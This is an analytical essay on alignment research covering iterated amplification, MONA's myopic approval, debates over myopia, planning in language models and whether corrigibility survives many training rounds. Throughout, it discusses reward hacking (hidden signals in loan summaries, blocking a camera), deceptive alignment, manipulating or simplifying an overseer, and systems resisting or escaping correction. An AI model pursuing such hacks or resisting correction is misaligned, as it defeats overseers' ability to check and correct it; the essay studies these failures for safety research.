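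The paper doesn't discuss where iterated amplification belongs on this scale, which depends on how the human H uses the copies of M. If H rates a transit plan using H's own idea of how planners would continue it, the approval belongs near the top of the table. If H asks copies of M how the plan will turn out, H is delegating to a predictor. If the copies act out the rest of the plan and H rates the result, the approval is based on a simulation that uses the AI's own policy.

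Re-estimating approval between rounds, the case in which the horizon grew on the railway, falls somewhere between delegation and simulation. On the railway, H can ask M what it would do at stage 3 and learn exactly what a simulation would show, because everyone knows where each action leads. In a messier setting, M's answers would be less reliable at first. As M improves, its answers get closer to what a simulation would show, so approval can move down the table toward simulation even if no one changes the procedure.

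If the copies describe the steps they would take, H can see "block the camera" in the list and reject the plan. The frozen decision-maker's loan score contained no reasons, so it did not allow this kind of check. Amplification would keep much of MONA's protection if H rated plans for reasons H understood and ignored any predicted success that nobody could explain. It would lose that protection if H learned to trust M's unexplained estimates because they kept proving accurate.

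### When predicting a result is as risky as seeing it

Ngo and Shah argued about this point in 2020, before anyone had tested it. Shah suggested that an overseer could wait for the whole sequence of actions to finish, look at the consequences, and approve or disapprove of each action separately. Ngo later called this "semi-myopia". The agent still wouldn't assign credit to its own actions, and the overseer would have much more information for judging them. For example, when an agent sends an email, the overseer may not know whether the email was good until the reply arrives.

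Ngo objected that the overseer would then do the same credit assignment the agent would have done. If ten actions together mislead the overseer into thinking the resulting situation is wonderful, the overseer will look back and approve of all ten, and training will reinforce the whole manipulative plan. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over some number of actions shouldn't let that many pass before rating them. He added that most deep reinforcement learning systems already wait until a sequence ends before using its rewards, so he had assumed both kinds of training would give feedback with the same information.

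In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues side with Ngo, saying that approval should not depend on direct observation of an action's consequences. They also thank him for conversations about how myopia can fail. The loan result supports their view, although it used a frozen model's decisions and no human reviewed a finished sequence.

Ngo also argued that cutting the sequence short isn't enough, because an overseer who predicts what comes next can be misled by the prediction. MONA has not refuted this stronger claim. In Ngo's example of the AI that writes a novel, the overseer rates each paragraph before the next exists. If the later chapters would persuade the overseer of some bad idea, predicting them accurately may persuade the overseer in advance, so that the overseer approves of the opening that leads to them.

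The overseer approves a paragraph this way only if they can foresee its later effect. In that respect MONA does better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which would reinforce the opening even if its effect surprised everyone. But an overseer can foresee that a plan will score well without understanding why. The paper gives an example from the loan task. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary and bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing that its score came from nationality.

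A rough calculation shows how good prediction can outrun understanding. Deciding by cash flow is right 70% of the time and deciding by nationality 100%, so a hidden signal raises accuracy by up to 0.3. Suppose the overseer's forecast captures a share q of that gain. Suppose also that the overseer recognises the signal with probability p and then subtracts 1 point. On average, the signal changes the approval by

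0.3q − p

If the forecast captures half the gain and the overseer recognises the signal 5% of the time, the result is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and one-step training favours the hidden signal. If the overseer recognises it 20% of the time instead, the result is −0.05, and training discourages it. An overseer who forecasts better but is no better at recognising hacks is therefore more dangerous than one who forecasts poorly. Amplification might improve both abilities, but it isn't guaranteed to improve them together.

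Shah mainly replied that overseers need not forecast and score outcomes at all. He thinks people act mostly on habits and rules of thumb, and start predicting consequences when they meet something new. For instance, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five, and they do so without adding up the results. An overseer who rates a loan summary by whether it is fair and relevant has a q of about zero. Ngo doubted that such ratings could train an agent to find new strategies, since nobody would have rules of thumb for them. He allowed that someone might learn to recognise good steps of reasoning and reward those without considering where they lead, but he thought this would be very hard.

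### Tampering with ratings and counting the future twice

Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has an incentive to influence its current rating. Decoupled approval (Uesato et al., 2020) addresses part of this problem. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the overseer to rate the other. Suppose the action it carries out breaks the rating form, so that the form always returns 10. That 10 is credited to the action the agent asked about, which is no more likely than usual to be one that breaks the form, so on average training does not reinforce tampering more than other actions.

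Decoupled approval works if the corruption doesn't depend on which action the agent asks about. That condition fails when an action is described so persuasively that the overseer overrates it, because the error then depends on the agent asking about that action. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar in spirit to MONA but reliant on stronger assumptions. Decoupling would not have helped in the frozen decision-maker experiment either, because the score there measured accuracy correctly and the agent had no need to corrupt it.

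Approval can also cause problems if developers treat it as an ordinary reward. Forward-looking approval is already an estimate of value, so summing it over many steps like a reward counts the same future outcomes repeatedly.

Suppose a new station is worth 10 when it opens, and the city is one step from opening it. With γ = 0.99, an overseer rates opening the station now at 10. Waiting a year gets 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, because the city can still open it next year. An agent trained with γ = 0 compares 10 with 9.9 and opens the station. An agent trained to maximise the discounted sum of these ratings can collect 9.9 every year by waiting forever, for a total of

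9.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 990

It will never open the station, since opening ends the project and pays only 10.

Slightly confusing reward with value is enough to cause this. Suppose the reward is correct except that each year of waiting also earns a small fraction ε of the value of being ready to open. Waiting forever is worth 10ε / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000ε. If ε is above 0.01, that is worth more than opening the station.

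This supports Shah's preference for one-step training on approval, since the same ratings are harmless at γ = 0 and disastrous at γ = 0.99. It also shows why it matters how developers count approval when they extend MONA to several steps. Farquhar and colleagues add up the immediate rewards over those steps and add approval only once, for what comes after them. Heath writes the objective as a sum of approvals over the whole horizon. The two objectives have the same form when the horizon is one step and approval is the only reward. Over four undiscounted steps, Heath's version would give the station agent 3 × 9.9 + 10 = 39.7 for waiting three years and then opening, compared with 10 for opening at once.

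### Learned overseers and the missing experiment

In the Camera Dropbox experiments, a program computed the approval from a known good policy. A real overseer would have to learn what to approve of. Heath replaced the computed approval with two simple classifiers, one that estimated the chance of intended behaviour and one that estimated the chance of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

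In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with computed approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. Most settings had only one run. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. One of the classifiers was also trained to recognise hacking, so this is a poor test of MONA's main claim, which is that it works when the overseer can't recognise hacking.

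MONA's experiments provide limited evidence about drift because none of them repeated amplification and distillation. The language-model tasks also had only two steps, so the horizon could hardly lengthen, and the longer tasks took place on a toy grid. The experiments show that the source of the approval can matter more than the discount factor, but they don't show how that source changes when an overseer relies on successive versions of the model.

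An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would need a task of perhaps ten steps with a known flaw in its measured reward, such as a longer version of the camera task in which a language model describes and takes the actions. They would train with γ = 0 for ten rounds, starting each round from the last distilled model, and compare several sources of approval:

- the overseer's own predictions, with no help from any model
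- predictions made with the help of the first-round model in every round
- predictions made with the help of the newest model
- scores from letting the newest model finish the task

The researchers would then measure how often each agent hacked and how many steps its hacks took. If hacks grew longer over the rounds when the newest model helped with predictions, but not when the first-round model did, re-estimation would be acting as the critic that Ngo's argument requires. If hacks grew longer only when the newest model finished the task, the defenders could say that predictions keep the loop tied to what the overseer understands. The newest model might also just forecast better, so the researchers would have to match the two models' accuracy, perhaps by adding noise to the better one's predictions.

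They would also need to confirm that ordinary reinforcement learning learns the hack. Otherwise, not seeing it under another training method would tell them little. The DeepMind team had this problem in a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding information in their bids, but always went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. There was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent, and the team left the environment out of its main results.

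## Whether training on one step at a time produces short-sighted reasoning

Setting γ = 0 limits which signals reinforce an action, but it doesn't limit how a model works out which action will score well. As Ngo argues, an agent does well by estimating Q*, whether it learns from Q* with γ = 0 or from the reward. To estimate the cost of skipping maintenance for a year, the agent probably has to reason about later years.

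Shah agreed, and thought myopic training was especially unlikely to produce myopic cognition in a generally intelligent system. Hubinger, who hopes for myopic cognition more than anyone else in the debate, says developers would have to do much more than use myopic training to ensure it. He also finds it plausible that non-myopic training could produce a myopic reasoner.

Shah, Ngo and Hubinger disagree about how much it matters whether a model reasons myopically. Shah values myopic training because small errors in approval rarely encourage catastrophes, and that argument doesn't depend on how the model reasons. Ngo says nobody has specified "myopic thinking" well, and expects that ordinary training could produce it at least as easily as myopic training. Hubinger cares about myopic reasoning because he sees it as a solution to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training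 so that it can pursue some other aim later. Such a model gives up something now to gain more in a later episode, and a model that gives later episodes no weight has no reason to do that.

### What would make the model an imitator

One participant in the 2020 debate asked Hubinger what would make myopic training favour a model that works out what HCH would do now over one that works out how to achieve X, if X is a goal HCH pursues.

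Wherever HCH takes the best available step toward X, both models give the same answer and get the same score. Training can separate them only where HCH does something else. Suppose X is getting a new line built, and H's refusal to mislead residents changes the answer to one question in 1,000. On that question, the imitator gives H's answer a probability of 99% and the goal-pursuer gives it 1%, so the goal-pursuer's loss is higher by ln 99, or about 4.6 nats. Averaged over all the questions, the difference is 0.0046 nats per question, so training favours imitation, but only slightly. A model could also remove the penalty by pursuing X and memorising the exceptions, but it would then have no exception for a scruple that never came up in training. In approval-based amplification, the penalty exists only if H notices the misleading answer and objects.

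Hubinger defended the imitator in a later exchange with people arguing for what they took to be the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment. They said an imitator of a far-sighted process either misses the far-sighted reasoning, and with it the useful work, or copies all of it, including any deception. This resembles Demski's objection to the phrase "myopic imitation". Hubinger agreed that imitating something deceptive produces deception, but said developers should imitate something that isn't deceptive. He gave HCH as an example because he thought it was safe but too slow to run directly, though he thought it probably wasn't capable enough to be the whole solution.

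He also conceded that a model that merely behaves like the person it imitates, with no other guarantee, isn't safe to amplify, because it may have some other objective that happened to produce the right answers. He hopes there are fairly simple models whose objective concerns only their own output. Such a model wouldn't seize more computers to imitate HCH better, because its objective doesn't refer to the state of the world. Whether training would find one is an open empirical question.

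### A blank answer that makes the human easier to predict

Hubinger also wants an imitator because a model trying to minimise its total error might give less useful answers to make H easier to predict. In his example, the model, M, outputs a blank string. H gets no help, so M only has to predict an unaided human rather than a human assisted by M.

Suppose M's loss on a question is 2 nats when H draws on several detailed subanswers, and 0.5 when the subanswers are blank and H gives a stock reply. Leaving a subanswer blank adds 6 nats to M's loss on the subquestion, because H would have written something there. The blank also lowers M's loss by 1.5 nats on each later question it affects, so M's total loss rises by 4.5 nats if it affects one question and falls by 9 if it affects ten. Myopic training penalizes the blank for the added 6 nats but doesn't reward it for the later reductions, because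 it treats H's later answers as fixed text to match. M's motive for leaving blanks would have to come from somewhere else, such as a general tendency to reduce loss that it picked up in earlier training.

Hubinger concludes that myopia improves performance here, because a model that just matches H on each question gets closer to HCH. He warns that a competitive model might only appear myopic.

Once some blanks exist, they can spread without any motive. Suppose H consults three copies of M on each question, and each blank reply independently has a probability p of making H give up and leave the answer blank too. If a share bₙ of M's answers are blank in round n, and M imitates H exactly, then

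bₙ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − p·bₙ)³

With p = 0.2, blanks fall from 1% to 0.6% and then 0.36%. With p = 0.5, they rise from 1% to 1.5% and then 2.2%, and level off at 76%. A small share of blanks grows if p is above 1/3 and shrinks if p is below it. A perfect imitator passes the blanks on, because H's answers now contain them. A gradual change toward shorter, more conventional verdicts could spread in the same way, and H might not notice it, though H would surely notice blank pages.

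*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (a post mostly written by GPT-4 and vouched for by its human author) separates three properties that people call myopia. A model can fail to think about the future, give no weight to its accuracy on later predictions, or choose its output without regard to that output's effects, which the post calls consequence-blindness. It argues that ordinary language-model training aims at consequence-blindness, because the training text already exists and the model's output can't change it. That argument doesn't hold when a model trains on text that models helped to write, as M does in every round of amplification.

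### Short-sighted learners inside an outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the early experiments on this kind of feedback. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. The researchers call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and they built simple tests of when a change in the training procedure reveals one.

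In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the agent should still defect because only the current step counts, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. A similar test used supervised learning, with two random targets that each average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the first target makes that prediction worse but removes the randomness from the second target at the next step.

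Ordinary agents with no outer loop passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent still had γ = 0, and the rewards were unchanged. Yet agents in large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate. A few agents cooperate by chance and earn more, so the outer loop copies them.

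Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms and tested each separately. The first is selection over a longer period, which they tested with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. The loop produced cooperation only when T was above 1. The second is a correlation between the agent's policy and its situation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, and that earlier action raises its current reward.

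One experiment used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop to isolate the correlation. This agent can't see its previous action and usually repeats it, so its average reward for cooperating comes mostly from the 0 in the table, and its average reward for defecting mostly from the −1/2. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. The result needed a particular starting point, which included one false memory of defecting, and without it the agent always learned to defect.

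Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that when one learner cooperates, a different one benefits. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary learners, except that small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also fixed every Q-learning run, but it failed in a simulated news service. There, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers, and swapping had no significant effect on those changes. The researchers think swapping doesn't suit the news service because the copies become so different that the best behaviour differs between them.

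### When an amplification loop would select for foresight

An outer loop of this kind needs learners that compete, a score they can raise through their own earlier influence, and a step that copies the winners. The simplest version of amplification trains a single chain of models, each to imitate H. These models don't compete, however many rounds are run, so this version probably doesn't act as such a loop.

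Developers could add the competition without meaning to. Suppose they train ten candidates in each round, let each one assist its own copy of the process, and keep the candidate that best predicts H. Nine candidates write detailed subanswers and have a loss of 2 nats. The tenth happens to write sparse ones, which makes H more predictable, and has a loss of 0.5 nats. The developers keep the tenth and train the next ten from it. After several rounds, they could have a model that reliably makes H predictable even though no candidate ever reasoned about the future.

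They can avoid this by scoring all ten candidates on the same answers, which H writes with help from some other model. The tenth candidate then gains nothing from its thin subanswers. This works like context swapping and may share its weakness, since people who work with one candidate for a long time may start asking different questions from people who work with another.

The correlation could also appear in approval-based amplification. If H rates each action partly by how well the railway is running, the current model gets credit for maintenance that an earlier version did. H can prevent this by comparing the actions available in the same situation. Similarly, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma that could see its previous action would find that defecting earns half a point more than cooperating, whether it had cooperated or defected before.

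### Planning in models that predict the next word

Language models trained to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time are the best-studied case of large-scale imitation, and they do look ahead. The loss on a text x₁, …, xₙ is

−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and each term is lowest when the model gives the true probability of the next token. A model with unlimited capacity therefore never has to sacrifice one prediction for another. A real model has limited capacity, and in a transformer, later positions can read what the model computed at earlier ones. Training can thus favour a computation at one position because it helps at a later position.

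In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much language models do pre-caching, which means computing something that is useless for the current token but useful for later ones. The rival explanation, which they call breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the current token also happens to help later. To compare the two, they used myopic training, in which errors at later positions cannot adjust earlier computations. On an artificial task that required preparation, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, against 1.26 for always guessing zero. On English text, GPT-2, a small model, had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33.

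Small models did almost as well on English without pre-caching as with it. The gap grew with model size, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* mentions informal experiments with the same trend.

Blocking that signal doesn't remove everything forward-looking either. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the training signal for an internal feature into three parts: its use for the next token, its use at later positions (pre-caching), and a part that arises because the model applies the same parameters at every position. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello learns to represent even squares that have no effect on the legal next moves. For those squares, the shared parameters contributed between 2.93 and 9.91 on the paper's measure of influence, and pre-caching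 between 0.55 and 3.05. A feature that is useful at one position can therefore also appear at others where it isn't. Similarly, if M learns to forecast ridership because some questions ask for it, M can use the same computation on questions that don't.

More recent work looks for plans directly. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if an internal feature represents a later token and causally influences both that token and the ones leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply a similar standard to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In models that plan, a feature for a word such as "accountant" causes the model to write "an" instead of "a". This ability grows with model size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even the large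 ones seldom plan far ahead.

A model can also hold information about a later word without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined rhyming in several families of open models. At the line break, all the Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and all the Llama-3 models up to 70 billion had information suitable for planning, but they relied on the last word before the break throughout the next line. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on text from an artificial grammar mainly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared much further ahead, even when they were trained only to predict the next token.

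Training on single tokens therefore produces some planning, though the planning is mostly short-range and depends on the model's size and the task. Since planning increases with size, these results may understate how much the largest current systems plan.

### Planning a sentence and steering a reader

A model that chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming has planned its own text, but hasn't chosen it to influence what a reader will do. Even this planning may only help the model predict the current token. In a discussion of GPT-3, one commenter argued that the model must look ahead, because it has to guess whether an animal is a tiger or an orangutan before it can choose between "a" and "an". The researchers replied that guessing the animal improves the prediction of "an" itself, so the model isn't sacrificing performance on the current token to do better on later ones.

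*Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, a 2022 experiment by Evan Murphy and a colleague, gave models more than 1,000 prompts that asked them to choose between options A and B with equal probability, where one option contained offensive or false text. Three of OpenAI's four InstructGPT models gave a noticeably lower probability to the letter in front of the bad option. The researchers first took this as a sign that the models anticipated having to write the bad text. They later realised that a myopic model could do the same if it had learned to avoid any letter next to offensive words. They also learned that OpenAI had trained most of these models to imitate demonstrations and highly rated samples, not by the reinforcement learning they had assumed.

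They proposed better tests. If the steering comes from anticipation, it should be stronger when the prompt implies that the model will have to repeat the whole option. Another test uses a word that is followed by ordinary varied English 9,999 times out of 10,000, and once by an odd symbol and a long run of the letter "a". A model that steers toward easy text would choose the odd symbol much more often than once in 10,000.

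Even a positive result would concern only a single passage. One critic pointed out that beam search, which compares several continuations before settling on one, could remove almost all short-sightedness within a sentence while hardly changing whether a system is aligned. In Hubinger's blank string example, by contrast, M would accept a worse score on one answer to get better scores on answers to other questions. Murphy and his colleague would have been very surprised to find such a trade-off in GPT-3.

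Imitation complicates any such test. A consequence-blind model that predicts a power-seeking politician will write power-seeking plans that serve the politician in the text. In *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS*, Krueger proposed putting language models through his prisoner's dilemma. If a model cooperates after a prompt explains the game, it may just be imitating a sensible player. He preferred to fine-tune the model on the game with γ = 0, and would treat cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign. That conclusion seems too strong, because his own Q-learning agents sometimes cooperated due to a quirk in how they averaged rewards. He also noted that his paper is probably in the model's training data, so the model might recognise the test.

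### What to measure across rounds

Amplification allows a better test than a single model does, because researchers control which of M's answers reach H. They could randomly give each subquestion one of two labels. H would see the answers under one label and use them to write later training answers, while nobody would read the answers under the other. H's answers would be the training target under both labels, and M's answers would be scored the same way, so a model that simply matches H should not treat the labels differently.

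Suppose M's answers average 200 words in round one. Their length in round ten would help to separate the explanations:

| Length when H reads the answer | Length when nobody does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 200 words | M imitates H, and H's answers haven't changed |
| 150 words | 150 words | H's answers have become shorter, and M imitates them |
| 150 words | 200 words | M's answers depend on whether they will influence H |

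Researchers would also have to check how much the answers help H, since a shorter answer can be better. They would need to run the loop with and without a contest between candidates, because selection alone could produce the result in the last row by favouring a model with a fixed tendency to write less under one label.

They could distinguish that habit from reasoning about H by adapting the causal tests for planning. They would look in M for a feature that represents H's next reply, suppress it, and see whether the gap between 150 and 200 words closes. If it does, M's answer depends on a prediction of how H will react. If the gap stays, M has more likely learned to write less whenever it sees the label.

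This test might miss a model that pursues H's goal X, because such a model could write equally full answers under both labels. To look for it, researchers could keep some cases out of training in which H's scruples conflict with X, and ask H separately what to do in each. One case might offer a chance to get a line approved by hiding its noise levels from residents. An imitator should refuse about as often as H does, in late rounds as well as early ones. If M refuses less and less often while H's answers stay the same, the rounds are preserving X without H's scruples.

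## Whether corrigibility survives many rounds

A system that plans thirty years ahead is much less worrying if people can still stop it in year two. Corrigibility is a disposition to keep humans informed and able to correct, redirect or switch off the system. In his post *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano explains why he expects it to survive amplification. That expectation is an important part of his optimism about the method.

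### Why a nearly corrigible system might improve

An agent generally prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so if it has learned a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it passes the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. It can do this with only a rough idea of those preferences, because even a rough idea includes the overseer's wish for the next version to be more accurate. Christiano concludes that developers only need to hit a broad "basin of attraction" rather than a narrow target, because a system that starts anywhere in the basin moves toward better behaviour.

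One participant in a later discussion imagined an AI that follows instructions only when people ask politely. Its owner could fix this by politely asking it to turn itself into an AI that follows all instructions. Another participant agreed that owners could fix most flaws this way, but thought a system that runs for long enough would probably develop one they couldn't fix.

In amplification, H writes the answers used to train M's successor. M helps H but doesn't design the successor, so it can assist correction only through what it tells H. If M tends to play down the noise of new railway lines, H might ask copies of M what earlier reports left out, and a corrigible M would mention the noise. Christiano accepts that the combined system's values may drift as it becomes more capable. He expects it to keep correcting the drift unless the drift grows large enough to destroy its corrigibility.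 Nayebi (2026) instead explicitly requires that any successors a corrigible agent constructs also respect shutdown commands.

Christiano expects M to start out corrigible because it would act on the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the off switch work. He expects such preferences to be easy to predict, and thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to devise one that does. He is much less confident about an agent that shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because correction serves them, because a slight disagreement about those values would make the agent an adversary.

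He didn't claim to have proved any of this. He acknowledged that some small changes to a mind would move it out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations.

### Long plans that people can still stop

Horizon and corrigibility can vary separately, as four versions of a transit system show:

| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
|---|---|---|
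| Plans one year ahead | Postpones a repair, then does it when the city objects | Hides this year's delays so that the city won't intervene |
| Plans thirty years ahead | Reserves land for a station, then releases it when the city changes its mind | Signs contracts that the city can't cancel |

Even if the critics are right that repetition lengthens the horizon, the loop could still produce the system that gives the land back. But with a longer horizon, the model loses more by obeying, so the same disposition to accept orders has to outweigh a larger loss in later rounds. On the five-stage railway, suppose the city orders the model to stop at stage 2. At the start, a model that cared only about the railway's value would have stopped there anyway, so it loses nothing by obeying. After two rounds of re-estimated approval, it values stage 2 at 8.1, while stopping is still worth 1, so obeying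 means giving up 7.1.

In the comments under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano proposed building the restraint into the planning. A system that works backward from a goal may reach the step of making sure that a meddlesome human can't stop it, and it should recognise that step as bad. Christiano thinks that if H asks copies of M which behaviour is best according to values V, the result will never be robustly corrigible, however good the model of the user's preferences is. He would instead have H ask what to do given that V is the best guess about the user's values.

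If V gives too little weight to noise, the best plan according to V might keep noise figures from residents, because their complaints would delay the line. A planner who treats V as a guess has a reason to publish the figures and see whether anyone complains. Christiano thought it looked possible to present V as a guess in every subquestion, though this would require a larger tree of consultations, but he wasn't sure.

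### How much correction is enough

The basin argument depends on rates, and a toy model much like the earlier one for misalignment makes them explicit. The model is invented for illustration, and none of the participants in the dispute proposed it. Let x measure the system's departure from corrigibility, from 0 for none to 1 when no corrigibility is left. Each round changes it to

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)xₙ + e

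Here e is the new departure that a round adds, and c is the share of the existing departure that H and M together find and remove. (In the earlier model, c was the share that remained.) New departure comes from inexact imitation, badly chosen subquestions, or answers that persuade H of something false. Shah's claim that small errors in approval rarely encourage catastrophes is relevant to the size of e, while Christiano's claim is about c.

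With e = 0.01 and no correction, x reaches 1 after 100 rounds. With c = 0.05, x is 0.08 after 10 rounds and 0.18 after 50, and it levels off at e/c = 0.2. A correction of only 5% per round is therefore enough to keep the system mostly corrigible indefinitely.

But c probably falls as x grows, because H finds faults partly by asking M about them, and the further M has departed from corrigibility, the less its answers reveal. If c = 0.05(1 − x), each round removes 0.05x(1 − x) and adds 0.01, and these balance at x ≈ 0.28 and x ≈ 0.72. The upper value is the edge of Christiano's basin, and below it x returns to 0.28. At 0.70, a round removes 0.0105, so x falls. At 0.75, a round removes only 0.0094, so x rises, c shrinks further, and x never returns to 0.28.

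The basin can also disappear. Correction can remove at most 0.0125 in one round, at x = 0.5, so if e is larger than that, x rises from any starting point. With e = 0.013, x passes 1 after about 550 rounds. It spends more than 300 of those rounds between 0.4 and 0.6, moving so slowly that an observer could easily think it had settled.

The particular numbers are arbitrary, but the existence of a threshold doesn't depend on them. Whenever correction shrinks to zero as x approaches 1 and every round adds some new departure, either there is a point beyond which the system doesn't recover, or there is no basin at all. If a lengthening horizon means the system gives up more by obeying, and this raises e from round to round, the system could stay safely in the basin for a long time and then lose it without any unusually bad round.

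### Safe parts and inexact copies

In March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote his objections to amplification, and Christiano replied point by point. Two of the objections amount to reasons to expect a large e.

Yudkowsky argued that a system made of safe parts need not be safe. He used John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room may understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. Because the person doesn't understand the symbols, they can't make the room's restaurant orders reflect their own tastes. Similarly, good people can't make the result of a computation good by carrying out its steps if none of them understands it.

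Yudkowsky's test case was a set of agents that each run for one day, know arithmetic, and can learn algebra within that day. He asked how such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that takes calculus to understand, without blindly operating a larger intelligence. If none of them understands the method, none can tell whether someone is using it for good or evil.

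Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimization, and he told Wei Dai that a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned. But he thinks this happens only when something in the system is optimizing for the wrong thing, not whenever parts are combined. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't optimize for the wrong thing, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was whether difficult thinking can be split into pieces at all, and he hoped experiments on concrete tasks would settle it. The 2018 puzzles couldn't settle it because their decompositions were written by hand.

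The second objection is about imitation. Yudkowsky praised the idea that an exact copy of a trustworthy person is just as trustworthy as the person. Training that only checks results has no such guarantee, because it can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube but not that the program does nothing else, such as send hidden radio signals. Yudkowsky asked how quickly the guarantee disappears as the copy becomes less exact, and pointed out that this depends on how the copy is inexact. A slightly less intelligent copy is probably fine, but one that people merely can't tell from the original could differ in any way they can't detect.

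He also thought that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't distinguish from a historical master's than to build one that beats the master. So the first AI to imitate a human faithfully might already be dangerously powerful.

Christiano conceded that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He wanted imperfect copies of H to fail only through lack of competence, so that even a much less capable copy would be no less safe. To ensure this, a smarter overseer would have to inspect how M reached its answers, and developers would have to search for the situations in which M behaves worst. He said he would largely give up on the approach if someone convinced him that either task was impossible.

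Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about imitation, as Christiano's concession shows. The accuracy figures developers normally track are weak evidence about e, because a scruple such as H's refusal to mislead residents may affect only one answer in 1,000.

### What H can notice from a small piece of the task

Wei Dai's objection is mainly about c. Much of what people know about being helpful and leaving others in control is tacit, like a translator's feel for a language, and they can use it only when they see a whole request in context. Some versions of amplification show each copy of H only a small piece of the task, either because the whole is too large or because a long message might manipulate H. This restriction makes the overseer too literal. H might approve "minimise complaints about the new line" without seeing that the next step in the plan is to close the complaints office.

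Wei Dai considered whether the system could learn corrigibility later from outside sources, such as books or conversations with people, and saw the same difficulty. If the system learns from people in large pieces, it may corrupt them, and if it learns in small pieces, it doesn't get what it needs.

His main example in the discussion that followed was an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano called this incompetence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking to avoid being corrected. He hoped to find a simple core of reasoning that never works against correction, even if it understands people poorly at first, and to let amplification improve its understanding. Wei Dai replied that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano blamed his own writing and admitted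 that he had no simple definition. He still considered the post a reasonable, though not decisive, objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

The distinction between incompetence and resistance is a good one, but it only partly answers the objection. Even if a system never resists correction, someone still has to notice what needs correcting, and a literal-minded H notices less, so c in the toy model is small from the start. With c = 0.01 and e = 0.01, x climbs to 1 even though M never hides anything.

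The overseer may also be a learned substitute for a person, since people can't check every step. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) rejects amplification as a way to build powerful AI but defends approval-directed agents. The post compares such an agent to a man who takes pride in his honesty because someone he admires values it. He won't trick that person into thinking him honest, even if the trick would work, because he imagines the person being appalled as he considers it. The post leaves open what happens when the imagined person differs from the real one. Wei Dai raised a related worry in the comments, that no feedback would correct the imagined approval if it departed from what is actually good.

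### Faults that stay hidden during testing

Even an attentive H can correct only the faults that show. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares the developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but has to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake soon reveal every leak. After that, more tests don't help, and the builder needs a theory of waves and corrosion. The storm corresponds to an AI system that has helped with many research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does. A habit of deferring to people might seem reliable in early tests and fail when the system examines its reasons for deferring.

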